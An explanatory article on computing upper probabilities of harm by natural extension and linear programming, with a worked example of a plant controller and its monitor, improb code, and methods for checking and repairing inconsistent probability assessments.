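# Computing upper probabilities of harm by natural extension and linear programming

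## What is being computed, and from what

Natural extension is a method for finding the range of probabilities an event can have when a modeller knows only part of the probability model. The modeller states a few facts, such as a cap on a failure rate or the value of an average, and the method gives the highest and lowest probabilities of the event consistent with them. When the event is a harm, the highest probability is usually the one of interest, because the harm can't be more probable than that if the stated facts are true. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, a computer can find this probability by linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. The method belongs to the theory of imprecise probability, which uses sets of probability distributions instead of the single distribution used in ordinary probability theory.

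Some AI safety proposals, including the research programme called guaranteed safe AI, would make a system's release depend on an upper bound on its probability of causing harm, given a stated model of its environment. Developers can rarely supply a full probability distribution for such a model. For example, they may know how often an automated plant controller fails but not how often its monitor fails at the same time. They therefore need a bound that holds for every distribution consistent with what they know.

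### Outcomes, gambles and assessments

An outcome is one complete way the modelled situation can turn out, and exactly one outcome occurs. A world model consists of the list of outcomes and whatever the modeller states about how likely they are. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* gives an example with three outcomes. A contestant on a television show draws a green, red or black ball from an urn. Green pays 10,000 euros, red pays 5,000 and black pays nothing.

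The prize is a gamble, which is the theory's term for any quantity whose value depends on the outcome. No betting need be involved, so the peak temperature in a reactor vessel is also a gamble. An event is a set of outcomes, such as "the ball is not green". It is also treated as a gamble worth 1 if one of those outcomes occurs and 0 otherwise, so whatever holds for all gambles holds for events too.

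A probability distribution gives each outcome a non-negative number, and the numbers add up to 1. For the three colours, these numbers are g, r and b. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible values, weighted by these numbers, so the expected prize is 10,000g + 5,000r. For an event, the expected value is its probability.

An assessment is a stated lower or upper bound on an expected value. Suppose all that anyone knows about the urn is that the expected prize is at least 5,000 euros:

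10,000g + 5,000r ≥ 5,000

Since g + r + b = 1, the right-hand side equals 5,000g + 5,000r + 5,000b, and the inequality simplifies to g ≥ b. The assessment therefore means only that green is at least as likely as black. The credal set is the set of all distributions that satisfy every assessment. Here it contains the distribution for an urn with only red balls, the distribution for an urn that is half green and half black, and infinitely many others. An exact statement such as "the probability of red is 0.4" can be included as equal lower and upper bounds.

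### The upper probability of harm

Write H for the harm event, the set of outcomes that count as harm. Its upper probability is the highest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives it, and its lower probability is the lowest:

upper P(H) = max { P(H) : P in the credal set }

lower P(H) = min { P(H) : P in the credal set }

Drawing a black ball represents harm. Its probability b cannot exceed g, the probability of drawing green, and the two together cannot exceed 1, so b is at most 0.5. An urn that is half green and half black reaches this bound, so the upper probability of harm is 0.5. An all-red urn gives the lower probability, which is 0.

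The two notions mirror each other. Under any single distribution P(H) = 1 − P(not H), so whichever distribution makes harm most probable also makes its absence least probable, and

upper P(H) = 1 − lower P(not H).

Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, use this identity to put all their inputs into one form. For example, an upper bound of 0.01 on the probability of a failure is the same assessment as a lower bound of 0.99 on the probability that the failure does not occur.

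Natural extension derives the tightest bounds that the assessments imply for a new event or gamble. How tight these bounds are depends a good deal on the event or gamble. Miranda adds a second gamble on the urn, which pays nothing on green, 5,000 euros on red and 9,000 on black, and has an expected value of at least 4,000. The two assessments imply that a third gamble, paying 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 euros on the same colours, has an expected value between 2,800 and 3,000 euros. An urn with 20% green balls and 80% red ones gives the lower bound. This range is narrow, but the same assessments allow the probability of a black ball to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

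The figure of 0.5 for black is the sharpest upper bound because no distribution in the credal set exceeds it and at least one attains it. Such a distribution is called a worst-case distribution, and here it is the half-green, half-black urn. Looser bounds such as 0.6 and 0.9 are also valid, but no distribution in the set attains them. Justifying a lower figure requires information that excludes every worst-case distribution. Miranda's second prize does not exclude the half-and-half urn, where its expected value is 4,500 euros, above the 4,000 required. Learning that at most 30% of the balls are green lowers the bound to 0.3, which an urn with 30% green, 40% red and 30% black attains. New assessments can only remove distributions from the credal set, so they never raise the upper probability, as Nilsson (1986) notes in *Probabilistic Logic* about adding uncertain facts in general.

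A gap between the bounds can remain even when every stated probability is exact. Walley and his co-authors imagine three football teams, X, Y and Z, that play one another once. A forecaster gives a precise probability to each of the 27 possible patterns of wins, draws and losses, and wants the probability that X wins the tournament. In five patterns, X shares the lead on points with at least one other team, and goals or a random draw decide the winner. Those five have a total probability of 0.205. The patterns in which X certainly wins have a total probability of 0.325, so the probability that X wins lies between 0.325 and 0.53. When the forecaster adds fairly loose bounds on X's chances in each of the five tied patterns, the interval shrinks to roughly 0.40 to 0.49.

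Finding such a maximum by hand is practical only in tiny cases. A linear program is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum of unknown numbers when other weighted sums of them must be equal to, at least or at most some fixed numbers. One example is choosing the cheapest mix of foods that supplies enough of every nutrient. Here the unknowns are the probabilities of the outcomes. The probability of harm is the sum of some of them, and each assessment limits an expected value, which is a weighted sum of them. Because no unknown is multiplied by another, standard software can solve even quite large programs exactly.

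### A bound and a best guess

The more common way to deal with missing information is to choose one distribution that fits the facts and compute the answer from it. Boole (1854) did this in *On the Theory of Probabilities* and the chapters that follow it in his *Laws of Thought*, where he treated events as independent unless the data connected them. He wrote that this assumption rested on "our total ignorance of all these things", and he did not mean that the events were physically unrelated.

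One of his examples was the field opposite his window, which could flood from the River Lee or from the tide. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each cause is present on one occasion in five, that either is sure to flood the field, and that nothing else can. If the causes are independent, the probability of a flood is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Without that assumption, the data only place the probability between 0.2, if the two causes always coincide, and 0.4, if they never do, and the difference between 0.36 and 0.4 matters little.

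Boole's estimate can fall far below the upper probability when the event requires two things to happen together. He considered a species of seaweed and a kind of zoophyte that wash ashore only in storms. Suppose the chance of finding each is one day in ten. If the frequency of storms is unknown, his method treats the two finds as independent, and the chance of both is 0.01. If storms are known to come one day in five, his formula gives 0.05, five times as much. The upper probability is 0.1 in both cases, because the two may always arrive together. Boole granted that a beachcomber would rightly think the finds connected, but he attributed this to the further knowledge that storms are only occasional. That is a fair defence of his method as a rule for estimates, but it is less reassuring to someone who needs an upper limit, because adding a missing fact can multiply the estimate.

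Nilsson computed bounds on the probability of a statement Q, given that P has probability 0.6 and "if P then Q" has probability 0.9. The conditional is false only when P is true and Q is false, so that combination has probability 0.1, which leaves 0.5 for P and Q both being true. The remaining 0.4 covers the cases where P is false, and the given probabilities don't determine how it splits between Q and not-Q. The probability of Q can therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Nilsson also computed the maximum-entropy distribution, the most evenly spread one that fits the data. It splits the 0.4 equally, so Q has probability 0.7, the midpoint of the bounds.

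For some purposes, 0.7 is a better answer than "at most 0.9". Comparing two plans by their average cost requires a single number for each, and an upper probability may be far higher than any informed person expects. But if Q is the harm event, 0.7 is too low under many of the distributions that fit the data, and the data provide no evidence against those distributions. A single number also doesn't show how much information it is based on. Nilsson gives the example of a medical treatment, where having good evidence that it works in half of all cases differs from having no idea whether it works. Upper and lower probabilities distinguish these cases, because both are 0.5 in the first, while in the second the upper probability is 1 and the lower is 0.

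### From Boole to Walley

For Boole, the object of the theory of probabilities was to use the known probabilities of any events "to find the probability of some other event connected with them". He recognised that the data often determine only limits on that probability, and he gave rules for computing what he called major and minor limits. He admitted that these rules did not always give the narrowest limits. For cases where they did not, he sketched another procedure, which he had worked out at length some years earlier in a manuscript he then lost. In this procedure, one chooses constants that make a linear expression as large as possible while satisfying a series of linear inequalities, which is now called linear programming.

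The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who built a theory of probability on betting, solved the problem for unconditional probabilities in the 1930s and later called his result "the fundamental theorem of probability". Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, gives a short proof. When the probabilities of some events are fixed, the distributions that agree with any one of them form a flat slice through the set of all distributions, and the slices intersect in a connected region that includes its boundary. The probability of a new event varies continuously over that region, so its possible values form a closed interval, which is empty if the fixed probabilities contradict one another. When the interval is not empty, it contains its end points, so some distribution attains the bound. Lad, Dickey and Rahman, in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, extended the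 theorem from events to more general quantities and from exact inputs to bounds. De Finetti might not have welcomed the move to imprecise inputs. According to Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, his few remarks on the prospects of a theory of imprecise probabilities were mostly critical.

Theodore Hailperin formulated Boole's problem as a linear program in 1965. His key observation, as Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026) recount in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, was that the cells of a Venn diagram are enough to describe the problem. Each cell is an outcome, and the probability of any logical combination of the events is a sum of cell probabilities. However, n events make 2ⁿ cells, which is over a billion for thirty events. Nilsson brought the same construction to artificial intelligence in 1986, for use in expert systems. He noted that linear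 programming would solve the problem in principle, but that realistic problems were usually much too large.

The name "natural extension" comes from Peter Walley's theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). The term "credal set" is older; Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, traces the approach to Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). Walley defines the lower expected value of a gamble as the highest price a person is prepared to pay for it, up to an arbitrarily small margin. Natural extension finds the price that the person's other commitments already oblige them to pay for a new gamble. Miranda explains that this price equals the minimum expected value over the credal set. A modeller can therefore compute the same numbers without referring to bets, by assuming that one correct distribution exists and that the assessments narrow down where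 it lies.

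## Writing the assessments as a linear program

To set up the linear program, the modeller lists the outcomes and writes x(ω) for the unknown probability of outcome ω. The program for the upper probability of harm is:

maximise Σ x(ω) over the outcomes in H

subject to

x(ω) ≥ 0 for every outcome

Σ x(ω) = 1 over all outcomes

Σ g(ω)x(ω) ≤ b over all outcomes, for each assessment E[g] ≤ b

Here E[g] is the expected value of a gamble g, and g(ω) is its value in outcome ω. Each assessment adds one line of the last kind. These lines are usually called rows because software stores the weights of each one as a row of a table. Minimising the same sum gives the lower probability.

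In *Robustness of Natural Extension*, Troffaes and Hable (2011) write natural extension in this form for any gamble, with a harm event as a special case. They need only upper limits, because a lower limit on the expected value of g gives an upper limit on the expected value of −g. For example, if the expected value of g is at least 3, the expected value of −g is at most −3.

### A plant controller with a monitor

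An automated controller sends commands to a plant, and a separate monitor checks each command and tries to block the dangerous ones. For a single command, let F be the event that it is faulty, M the event that the monitor is down when the controller issues it, and H the event that it leads to harm. Each event either happens or doesn't, which gives eight combinations. If harm can occur only after a faulty command, two of the eight are impossible, and six outcomes remain. The last column of the table gives a distribution used below.

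| Outcome | Unknown | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty command, monitor down, harm | x₁ | 0.01 |
| Faulty command, monitor down, no harm | x₂ | 0 |
| Faulty command, monitor up, harm | x₃ | 0.001 |
| Faulty command, monitor up, no harm | x₄ | 0.009 |
| Sound command, monitor down | x₅ | 0 |
| Sound command, monitor up | x₆ | 0.98 |

The plant's engineers can support three assessments:

P(F) ≤ 0.02

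P(M) ≤ 0.01

P(H | F, not M) ≤ 0.1

The third assessment bounds a conditional probability. When a command is faulty and the monitor is up, harm follows at most one time in ten. The engineers don't know how often harm follows when the monitor is down, or how often the two failures coincide.

The first two assessments become rows directly, because P(F) is the sum of the first four unknowns and P(M) is x₁ + x₂ + x₅. The third limits a ratio, x₃/(x₃ + x₄), and a linear program can't contain a ratio of unknowns. Multiplying both sides by x₃ + x₄ turns it into x₃ ≤ 0.1(x₃ + x₄), which is linear. The complete program is:

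maximise x₁ + x₃

subject to

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≤ 0.02

x₁ + x₂ + x₅ ≤ 0.01

0.9x₃ − 0.1x₄ ≤ 0

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ = 1, with no unknown negative

The maximum is 0.011, and a short argument confirms it. Let t be the probability that a command is faulty while the monitor is down. Harm in that situation has probability at most t, since it may follow every time. A faulty command meets a working monitor with probability P(F) − t, and at most a tenth of those cases end in harm. Therefore

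P(H) ≤ t + 0.1(P(F) − t) = 0.1P(F) + 0.9t.

The right-hand side grows with both P(F) and t. The probability P(F) is at most 0.02, and t is at most 0.01 because it cannot exceed the probability that the monitor is down. So P(H) is at most 0.002 + 0.009 = 0.011.

The distribution in the table reaches this limit, so it is a worst-case distribution. Under it, the monitor is down only when the command is faulty, and harm follows whenever the monitor is down. When the monitor is up, it lets through a tenth of faulty commands, the most the third assessment allows. A fault in a shared power supply could produce a similar pattern by corrupting the command and disabling the monitor together.

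The same argument works for any three bounds. Write f for the bound on faulty commands, m for the bound on monitor outages and c for the bound on harm when the monitor is up. If m ≤ f, then

upper P(H) = m + c(f − m).

In the worst case, every outage coincides with a faulty command. The first term covers these outages, and the second covers the faulty commands issued while the monitor is working. If m is greater than f, the monitor may be down for every faulty command, so the bound is f.

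Outages account for 0.010 of the upper probability of 0.011. Multiplying the fault rate by the rate at which the monitor lets harm through gives only 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, because that calculation ignores outages. Even if the monitor never missed a dangerous command while running, so that c = 0, the upper probability would fall only to 0.010.

### Translating other kinds of statement

The table below gives the row for each common kind of statement. The plant examples show the form, and only the first and last belong to the program above.

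| Statement | Row | Example for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| A has probability at most b | P(A) ≤ b | At most 0.02 of commands are faulty: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≤ 0.02 |
| A has probability at least a | −P(A) ≤ −a | The monitor is down at least 0.001 of the time: −x₁ − x₂ − x₅ ≤ −0.001 |
| A has probability exactly p | P(A) = p | The monitor is down exactly 0.005 of the time: x₁ + x₂ + x₅ = 0.005 |
| The mean of g is at most b | Σ g(ω)x(ω) ≤ b | Harm stops the plant for 10 hours and a harmless fault for 1, with a mean of at most 0.05 hours per command: 10x₁ + x₂ + 10x₃ + x₄ ≤ 0.05 |
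| A is at least as likely as B | P(B) − P(A) ≤ 0 | A faulty command is at least as likely as an outage: x₅ − x₃ − x₄ ≤ 0 |
| A and B cannot both occur | Delete the outcomes in which both occur | The controller sends no faulty command during an outage: delete x₁ and x₂ |
| A has probability at most c if B occurs | P(A and B) − cP(B) ≤ 0 | Harm follows at most a tenth of faulty commands when the monitor is up: 0.9x₃ − 0.1x₄ ≤ 0 |

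An exact value can also be written as two upper limits, but a single equation is safer in software that rounds numbers. Troffaes and Hable give an example with two outcomes whose probabilities are at most 1/3 and at most 2/3. Only one distribution satisfies both limits. If the computer rounds 2/3 down, the limits add to less than 1 and no distribution satisfies them. If the second probability is instead set equal to 2/3, a rounding error only shifts the answer slightly.

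Rounding is also a reason to delete impossible outcomes. A row that limits an event's probability to at most 0 is mathematically equivalent, but Troffaes and Hable show that it is fragile however it is written, because the slightest rounding below 0 makes the program unsolvable. Deletion also makes the program smaller. Excluding outcomes can lower the upper probability of harm more than any of the numerical assessments. If an interlock stopped the controller from sending commands while the monitor was down, x₁ and x₂ would disappear, and the upper probability of harm would fall from 0.011 to 0.002.

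Comparisons let a modeller use judgements that come without numbers. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives the example of a football match in which the home team is no more likely to win than not, a win is at least as likely as a draw, and a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These three judgements place the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, that of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and that of a loss between 0 and 1/3. It is better to enter each assessment in the form in which someone made it, because replacing the comparisons with these intervals loses information. The intervals permit a win with probability 1/3 and a draw with probability 1/2, which contradicts the second judgement. Using them also weakens later answers. Given that the home team does not lose, the comparisons imply that it wins with probability at least 1/2, while the intervals give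 a lower bound of only 2/5.

*Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) uses the same match to show that many kinds of judgement fit into one program. "A win is between one and two times as probable as a draw" becomes two rows. Someone willing to bet on a loss at odds of 4 to 1 gives it a probability of at least 0.2. "If the match is not drawn, a win is very likely" becomes a lower bound on a conditional probability once somebody chooses a number for "very likely". Combining different kinds of judgement can tighten the bounds. For example, adding an exact probability of 0.4 for a win to the three comparisons narrows the probability of a loss from between 0 and 1/3 to between 0.2 and 0.3.

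The conditional row is the easiest to get wrong. In the plant example, 0.1 is the upper bound on the probability of harm given a faulty command and a working monitor. Entering it as a bound on the joint probability of all three events would give the row x₃ ≤ 0.1. That row has no effect, because faulty commands have probability at most 0.02, and the computed bound on harm would rise to 0.02.

In *Algorithms for Conditioning on Events of Zero Lower Probability*, Cozman writes conditional means in the same way, except that the gamble counts as 0 wherever the condition fails. If a faulty command stops the plant for at most two hours on average, then the stoppage time due to faulty commands, averaged over all commands, is at most 2P(F) hours. Walley and colleagues point out that such a row matches the conditional statement only when the condition has positive probability, but this doesn't affect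 the program for an unconditional bound on harm.

Some statements cannot be written as linear constraints. For example, the engineers may be sure that a faulty command is at least as dangerous with the monitor down as with it up. This compares x₁/(x₁ + x₂) with x₃/(x₃ + x₄), and clearing the fractions leaves products of unknowns. A statement that two failures are independent also produces such products. A modeller can leave these statements out and the bound remains valid, though it may be higher than necessary. If the worst-case distribution satisfies the omitted statement anyway, the omission has not changed the bound. In the plant example, the worst-case distribution has harm following every faulty command when the monitor is down and a tenth of them when it is up. This satisfies the engineers' comparison, so including it would leave the bound at 0.011.

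### Choosing the outcomes

The plant's list of outcomes could not include both "the command is faulty" and "the monitor is down", because they can happen together. It is harder to be sure that a list covers every possibility. For example, Nakharutai (2019), in *Linear programming algorithms for lower previsions*, gives a win, a draw and a loss as the possible results of a football match, but matches are sometimes abandoned.

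The list must also be fine enough to express every assessment. To build one, Walley and colleagues start with the assessments themselves. An assessment of A given B divides the possibilities into three groups: B does not occur, B occurs with A, or B occurs without A. An unconditional assessment divides them into two. The modeller combines the divisions from all the assessments and discards the logically impossible combinations. This can give a shorter list than combining the basic events. In one of their examples, five events have 32 combinations, but the six assessments distinguish only 20 of them.

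For the plant, the recipe produces five outcomes instead of six. None of the assessments concerns harm while the monitor is down, so "faulty command, monitor down" remains a single outcome, in which harm may or may not occur. The modeller can still find the upper probability by counting this whole outcome as harm, just as the forecaster in the earlier football tournament counted ties as possible wins for X. The upper probability is again 0.011.

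The shorter list of five outcomes becomes inadequate if the engineers learn, for example, that human operators prevent harm from at least half of the faulty commands sent while the monitor is down. With six outcomes, this is the row 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 0, and the upper probability falls to 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006. The row cannot be written with five outcomes, so the bound stays at 0.011, which is still valid but nearly twice as high as the information warrants.

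A list of outcomes that is finer than necessary does not make the result wrong. Suppose that the modeller splits every outcome into a day version and a night version, although no assessment mentions the time of day. Each row then gives the two versions the same weight, so only the sum of their unknowns matters, and that sum behaves like the original unknown. The only drawback is a longer list, which matters in models that already have almost too many outcomes to write down.

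A missing outcome is more dangerous, because leaving it out has the same effect as stating that its probability is 0. Adding an assessment can never raise the upper probability of harm, so the omission can make it too low but not too high. The error is also easy to overlook, because the claim that the outcome is impossible doesn't appear among the assessments.

The plant model contains a claim of this kind, that harm can occur only after a faulty command, and the bound of 0.011 depends on it. If a sound command can also cause harm, perhaps because a valve sticks, the list needs two more outcomes, for harm after a sound command with the monitor up and with it down. None of the three assessments limits the first of these, so a distribution can give it probability 1, and the upper probability of harm rises from 0.011 to 1.

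The remedy is to include the doubtful outcomes and limit their probability. If harm after a sound command has probability at most e, the upper probability of harm is 0.011 + e for any small e, so a limit of 0.002 gives 0.013. To cover causes that nobody has thought of, a modeller can add a catch-all outcome, count it as harm and limit its probability in the same way. The limit may be hard to justify, but stating it lets others question it. In his 1996 paper, Walley treats it as routine for a user who finds that the list is not exhaustive to add the missing possibilities and recompute the bounds.

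### Software

Any linear programming solver can solve the plant example using only the weights and limits given above. Many solvers minimise by default, in which case the user minimises −x₁ − x₃ and reverses the sign of the result.

The Python library improb accepts assessments more directly. Its documentation, improb's *Polyhedral Lower Previsions*, describes commands for setting an upper, lower or exact value for any gamble, with an optional condition. The plant example takes six lines, in which the software numbers the six outcomes from 0 to 5:

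```python
from improb.lowprev.lowpoly import LowPoly
plant = LowPoly(pspace=6, number_type='fraction')
plant.set_upper([1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0], '0.02')
plant.set_upper([1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0], '0.01')
plant.set_upper([0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0], '0.1', event=set([2, 3]))
print(plant.get_upper([1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0]))
```

Each list in square brackets is a gamble, with one value per outcome. The third assessment applies only to outcomes 2 and 3, in which the command is faulty and the monitor is up. The last line computes the upper probability of harm, which is 11/1000. The "fraction" setting makes the library calculate in exact fractions, which avoids the rounding problems described earlier.

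The improb library is old, however, and requires Python 2.7. Troffaes (2014) writes in *Improb* that he began it in 2008 to solve small examples of natural extension and made the last public release in 2011. *Software tools for Imprecise Probabilities*, a list kept by the Society for Imprecise Probabilities (SIPTA), marks improb as no longer maintained. The list has no such mark against murasyp, another Python package for upper and lower expected values, which Troffaes considers more general and more cleverly designed than improb.

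It is worth testing any software first on a problem with a known answer, such as Troffaes's example with four outcomes. A gamble X takes the values 1, 4, 3 and 2, and a gamble Y takes 1, 1, 5 and 5. With no assessments, the expected value of X can be anywhere from 1 to 4. If the expected value of Y is between 2 and 3, the range for X narrows to between 1.25 and 3.75. To check the upper figure by hand, let q be the total probability of the last two outcomes. The expected value of Y is 1 + 4q, so q is at least 0.25. X is at most 4 in the first two outcomes and at most 3 in the last two, so its expected value is at most 4 − q, which is at most 3.75.

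## Checking that the assessments are consistent

Assessments often come from different people and records, and they can contradict one another. If no distribution satisfies them all, the credal set is empty and there is no highest probability of harm to find. Software may still print a number, but Andersen (2011), in *How to use Farkas’ lemma to say something important*, warns that the values a solver returns for an unsolvable program are more or less arbitrary. Some software follows the convention that the maximum over an empty set is minus infinity, and a script that compares this result with a safety threshold would let the system pass. The consistency check therefore has to come before any bound is computed.

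### Sure loss

Assessments avoid sure loss if at least one distribution satisfies all of them. The name comes from betting. Lecture slides from NC State (2022) describe four possible outcomes, each with a stated upper probability of 0.2. The four probabilities could then add up to at most 0.8, so no distribution fits. Someone who used these figures as prices would sell a ticket on each outcome for $0.20, and each ticket would pay $1 if its outcome occurred. The seller would collect $0.80 and pay out $1 whatever happened. By a theorem on the slides, a combination of bets that is certain to lose exists exactly when the credal set is empty.

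Suppose that the plant's engineers find an incident log in which harm follows at least 2% of commands, and they add the assessment P(H) ≥ 0.02. The other three assessments give an upper probability of 0.011, so no distribution satisfies all four. There is also a direct proof. Multiply the rows for faulty commands, outages, harm with the monitor up, and the log by 0.1, 0.9, 1 and 1, and add them:

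0.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 0.9(x₁ + x₂ + x₅) + (0.9x₃ − 0.1x₄) − (x₁ + x₃) ≤ 0.002 + 0.009 + 0 − 0.02

Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

x₂ + 0.9x₅ ≤ −0.009.

This is impossible because no unknown can be negative. Someone who accepted the four corresponding bets in these proportions would lose at least 0.009 whatever the outcome.

### Contradictions between conditional assessments

Walley and colleagues show that this test misses some obvious contradictions. Suppose that P(A | B) is at least 0.6 and P(not A | B) is at least 0.5. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the bounds cannot both hold. But a bet conditional on B lapses if B does not occur, so someone who made both bets would lose only if B occurred, which is not a sure loss. The linear program also has solutions, since its rows add up to P(B) ≥ 1.1P(B), which is true if B has probability 0.

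In the plant, a contradiction of this kind would make the bound too low. Let B be a faulty command during an outage, and let A be harm. One expert says that harm follows at least 60% of such commands, and another says that at least 50% of them do no harm. The first statement alone leaves the upper probability of harm at 0.011, and the second alone lowers it to 0.006. Together they force x₁ and x₂ to be 0, so the program treats these commands as impossible because the experts disagree about how dangerous they are, and the upper probability falls to 0.002.

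Avoiding uniform loss is a stronger condition that excludes such cases. To state it, write each assessment as a lower bound cᵢ on P(Aᵢ | Bᵢ), using the certain event as Bᵢ if there is no condition. The corresponding bet has the payoff Gᵢ, which is Aᵢ − cᵢ if Bᵢ occurs and 0 otherwise. The assessments incur uniform loss if there are a positive number ε and non-negative weights λᵢ, not all zero, for which

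Σ λᵢ(Gᵢ + εBᵢ) ≤ 0 in every outcome.

Adding εBᵢ to a bet is equivalent to lowering its bound by ε, so the contradiction must remain when every bound is lowered slightly. For the bounds of 0.6 and 0.5, two bets of size 1 together lose 0.1 whenever B occurs, and the inequality holds for any ε up to 0.05. Without ε, the test would reject some consistent assessments, such as P(A | B) = 1, because a bet based on that assessment can never win.

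The two conditions are equivalent if the assessments guarantee every conditioning event a positive probability, and in particular if all the assessments are unconditional. To show that the assessments avoid uniform loss, it is enough to find one distribution that satisfies every row and gives every conditioning event a positive probability. The worst-case distribution for the original plant example does this, since it gives probability 0.01 to a faulty command occurring while the monitor works.

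### Two algorithms

Walley and his co-authors give two algorithms for the check, and three more for computing conditional bounds. Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Write every assessment as a lower bound, and form the bets Gᵢ.
2. Choose a small ε that is larger than the computer's rounding error but much smaller than the rounding in the assessments. The authors used values from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰.
3. Solve one linear program to look for weights that satisfy the inequality above. If there are any, the assessments are definitely inconsistent. If there are none, they are almost certainly consistent.
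4. For a guarantee, look again with ε = 0. If there are still no weights, the assessments definitely avoid uniform loss. If weights exist only for ε = 0, try a smaller ε or use Algorithm 2.

The first pass can miss a contradiction that is smaller than ε. The authors constructed an example with six assessments, most stated to two decimal places, that contain a contradiction the first pass detects at ε = 10⁻⁸ but not at 10⁻⁷. In their more realistic examples, the first pass was always right. Step 4 can't determine whether the assessments are consistent if any probability is exact, because the bets for its lower and upper bounds cancel out and so always satisfy the inequality with ε = 0.

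Algorithm 2 gives a definite answer in every case:

1. Put all the assessments on a list.
2. For the assessments on the list, find weights λᵢ ≥ 0 and numbers τᵢ between 0 and 1 that make the sum of the τᵢ as large as possible, subject to Σ λᵢGᵢ + Σ τᵢBᵢ ≤ 0 in every outcome.
3. Each τᵢ will be either 0 or 1. If all of them are 1, the assessments incur uniform loss and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, remove every assessment whose τᵢ is 0.
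4. If the list is now empty, the assessments avoid uniform loss. If not, return to step 2.

This algorithm doesn't need a small ε because the weights can be as large as necessary. A bet that loses a billionth of a unit loses a whole unit when multiplied by a billion. In the plant with the two disagreeing experts, the first round gives τ = 1 for their two statements and τ = 0 for the other three assessments. The second round includes only those two statements and gives τ = 1 for both, so they contradict each other. With k assessments, the algorithm solves at most k linear programs, and if it finds a contradiction, the final list is the largest set of assessments that incurs uniform loss.

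### Choosing a solver

The check for sure loss can search for a distribution that satisfies the assessments or, equivalently, for a combination of bets that loses in every outcome. *Improved Linear Programming Methods for Checking Avoiding Sure Loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018) compares three methods on both forms. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region of permitted solutions, while the affine scaling and primal-dual methods move through its interior. In the search for losing bets, the only corner is the point where every bet is zero, so the simplex method can take many steps without improvement. The other two methods can stop as soon as they find any losing combination, because scaling up its bets would increase the loss without limit.

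The tests covered every combination in which the number of gambles and the number of outcomes were each a power of 2 from 2 to 256, using 1,000 random consistent sets and 1,000 random inconsistent ones. For a consistent set, the researchers drew 32 random distributions and took each gamble's lowest expected value among them as its lower bound. For an inconsistent set, they added one gamble whose bound was 0.05 too high. This inconsistency is hard to detect because removing that one gamble would restore consistency.

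On small problems, the methods took about the same time. On large ones, the improved primal-dual method was at least three times as fast as any other. Searching for losing bets was faster than searching for a distribution when gambles greatly outnumbered outcomes, and slower when outcomes greatly outnumbered gambles. The authors conclude that the simplex method is a poor choice for this check. However, they compared a simplex program from 2002 with their own versions of the other two methods, so the results may not carry over to current commercial solvers.

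### Slack assessments

Consistent assessments can still be looser than necessary. Suppose the plant's engineers drop the incident log and state that P(H) is at most 0.05. This is consistent with the other assessments, but they already imply an upper bound of 0.011. Assessments are coherent if they avoid uniform loss and none of their bounds can be tightened using the others, which means each bound equals its natural extension. Checking coherence requires solving one more linear program for each assessment.

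In one of the tied patterns of the earlier football tournament, the forecaster puts X's chance of winning between 0.6 and 1, and in another between 0.65 and 0.8. Walley and his co-authors add the assessment that X wins with probability at most 0.625 if either of these two patterns occurs. That probability is a weighted average of X's chances in the two patterns. Since the chance in the second pattern is at least 0.65, the chance in the first can't also be above 0.625, and natural extension lowers its upper bound from 1 to 0.625. If the added assessment is 0.65 instead, the upper bound for the first pattern stays at 1, because the second pattern could carry all the weight in the average.

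Slack bounds do not affect the upper probability of harm, because natural extension uses the tighter bounds implied by the other assessments. They are still worth showing to the people who supplied them, who may not have realised what their other statements imply. In *Characterizing coherence, correcting incoherence*, Quaeghebeur considers it appropriate to tighten the bounds when those people give informed consent.

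### Finding the conflict

When a solver finds that a program has no solution, it can report a Farkas certificate, which is a set of weights that proves this, like the 0.1, 0.9, 1 and 1 used above. Any assessment with a weight of zero does not contribute to that contradiction. The certificate can also be used to test a proposed repair because, as Andersen points out, the program stays unsolvable as long as the certificate remains valid. For example, raising the limit on faulty commands from 0.02 to 0.05 only changes the −0.009 to −0.006, so the plant's four assessments would still contradict one another.

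Some solvers can also look for a minimal conflicting set, which becomes consistent if any one member is removed. SAS's documentation, *The Linear Programming Solver*, describes an option for this and notes that a program may contain several such sets. A repair then has to remove or change at least one member of each. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter prove in *Some Structural and Algorithmic Properties of the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem* that finding the smallest conflicting set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. These searches work on the rows of the program, so they miss a uniform loss that leaves the program solvable. Algorithm 2 can detect such a loss.

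The plant's four assessments form a minimal conflicting set, so withdrawing any one of them restores consistency. The resulting bounds are very different:

| Assessment withdrawn | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Harm follows at least 0.02 of commands | 0.011 |
| The monitor is down for at most 0.01 of commands | 0.02 |
| Harm follows at most 0.1 of faulty commands when the monitor is up | 0.02 |
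| At most 0.02 of commands are faulty | 0.109 |

The numbers alone can't show which assessment is wrong.

### Repairing the assessments

When possible, the best repair is to check where the assessments came from. The engineers might learn that the incident log counts near misses as harm, and could then withdraw that assessment and return to 0.011. Or they might learn that some of the recorded harm followed sound commands, which the list of outcomes rules out. All four assessments could then be correct, and adjusting the numbers would not reveal that the error is in the list.

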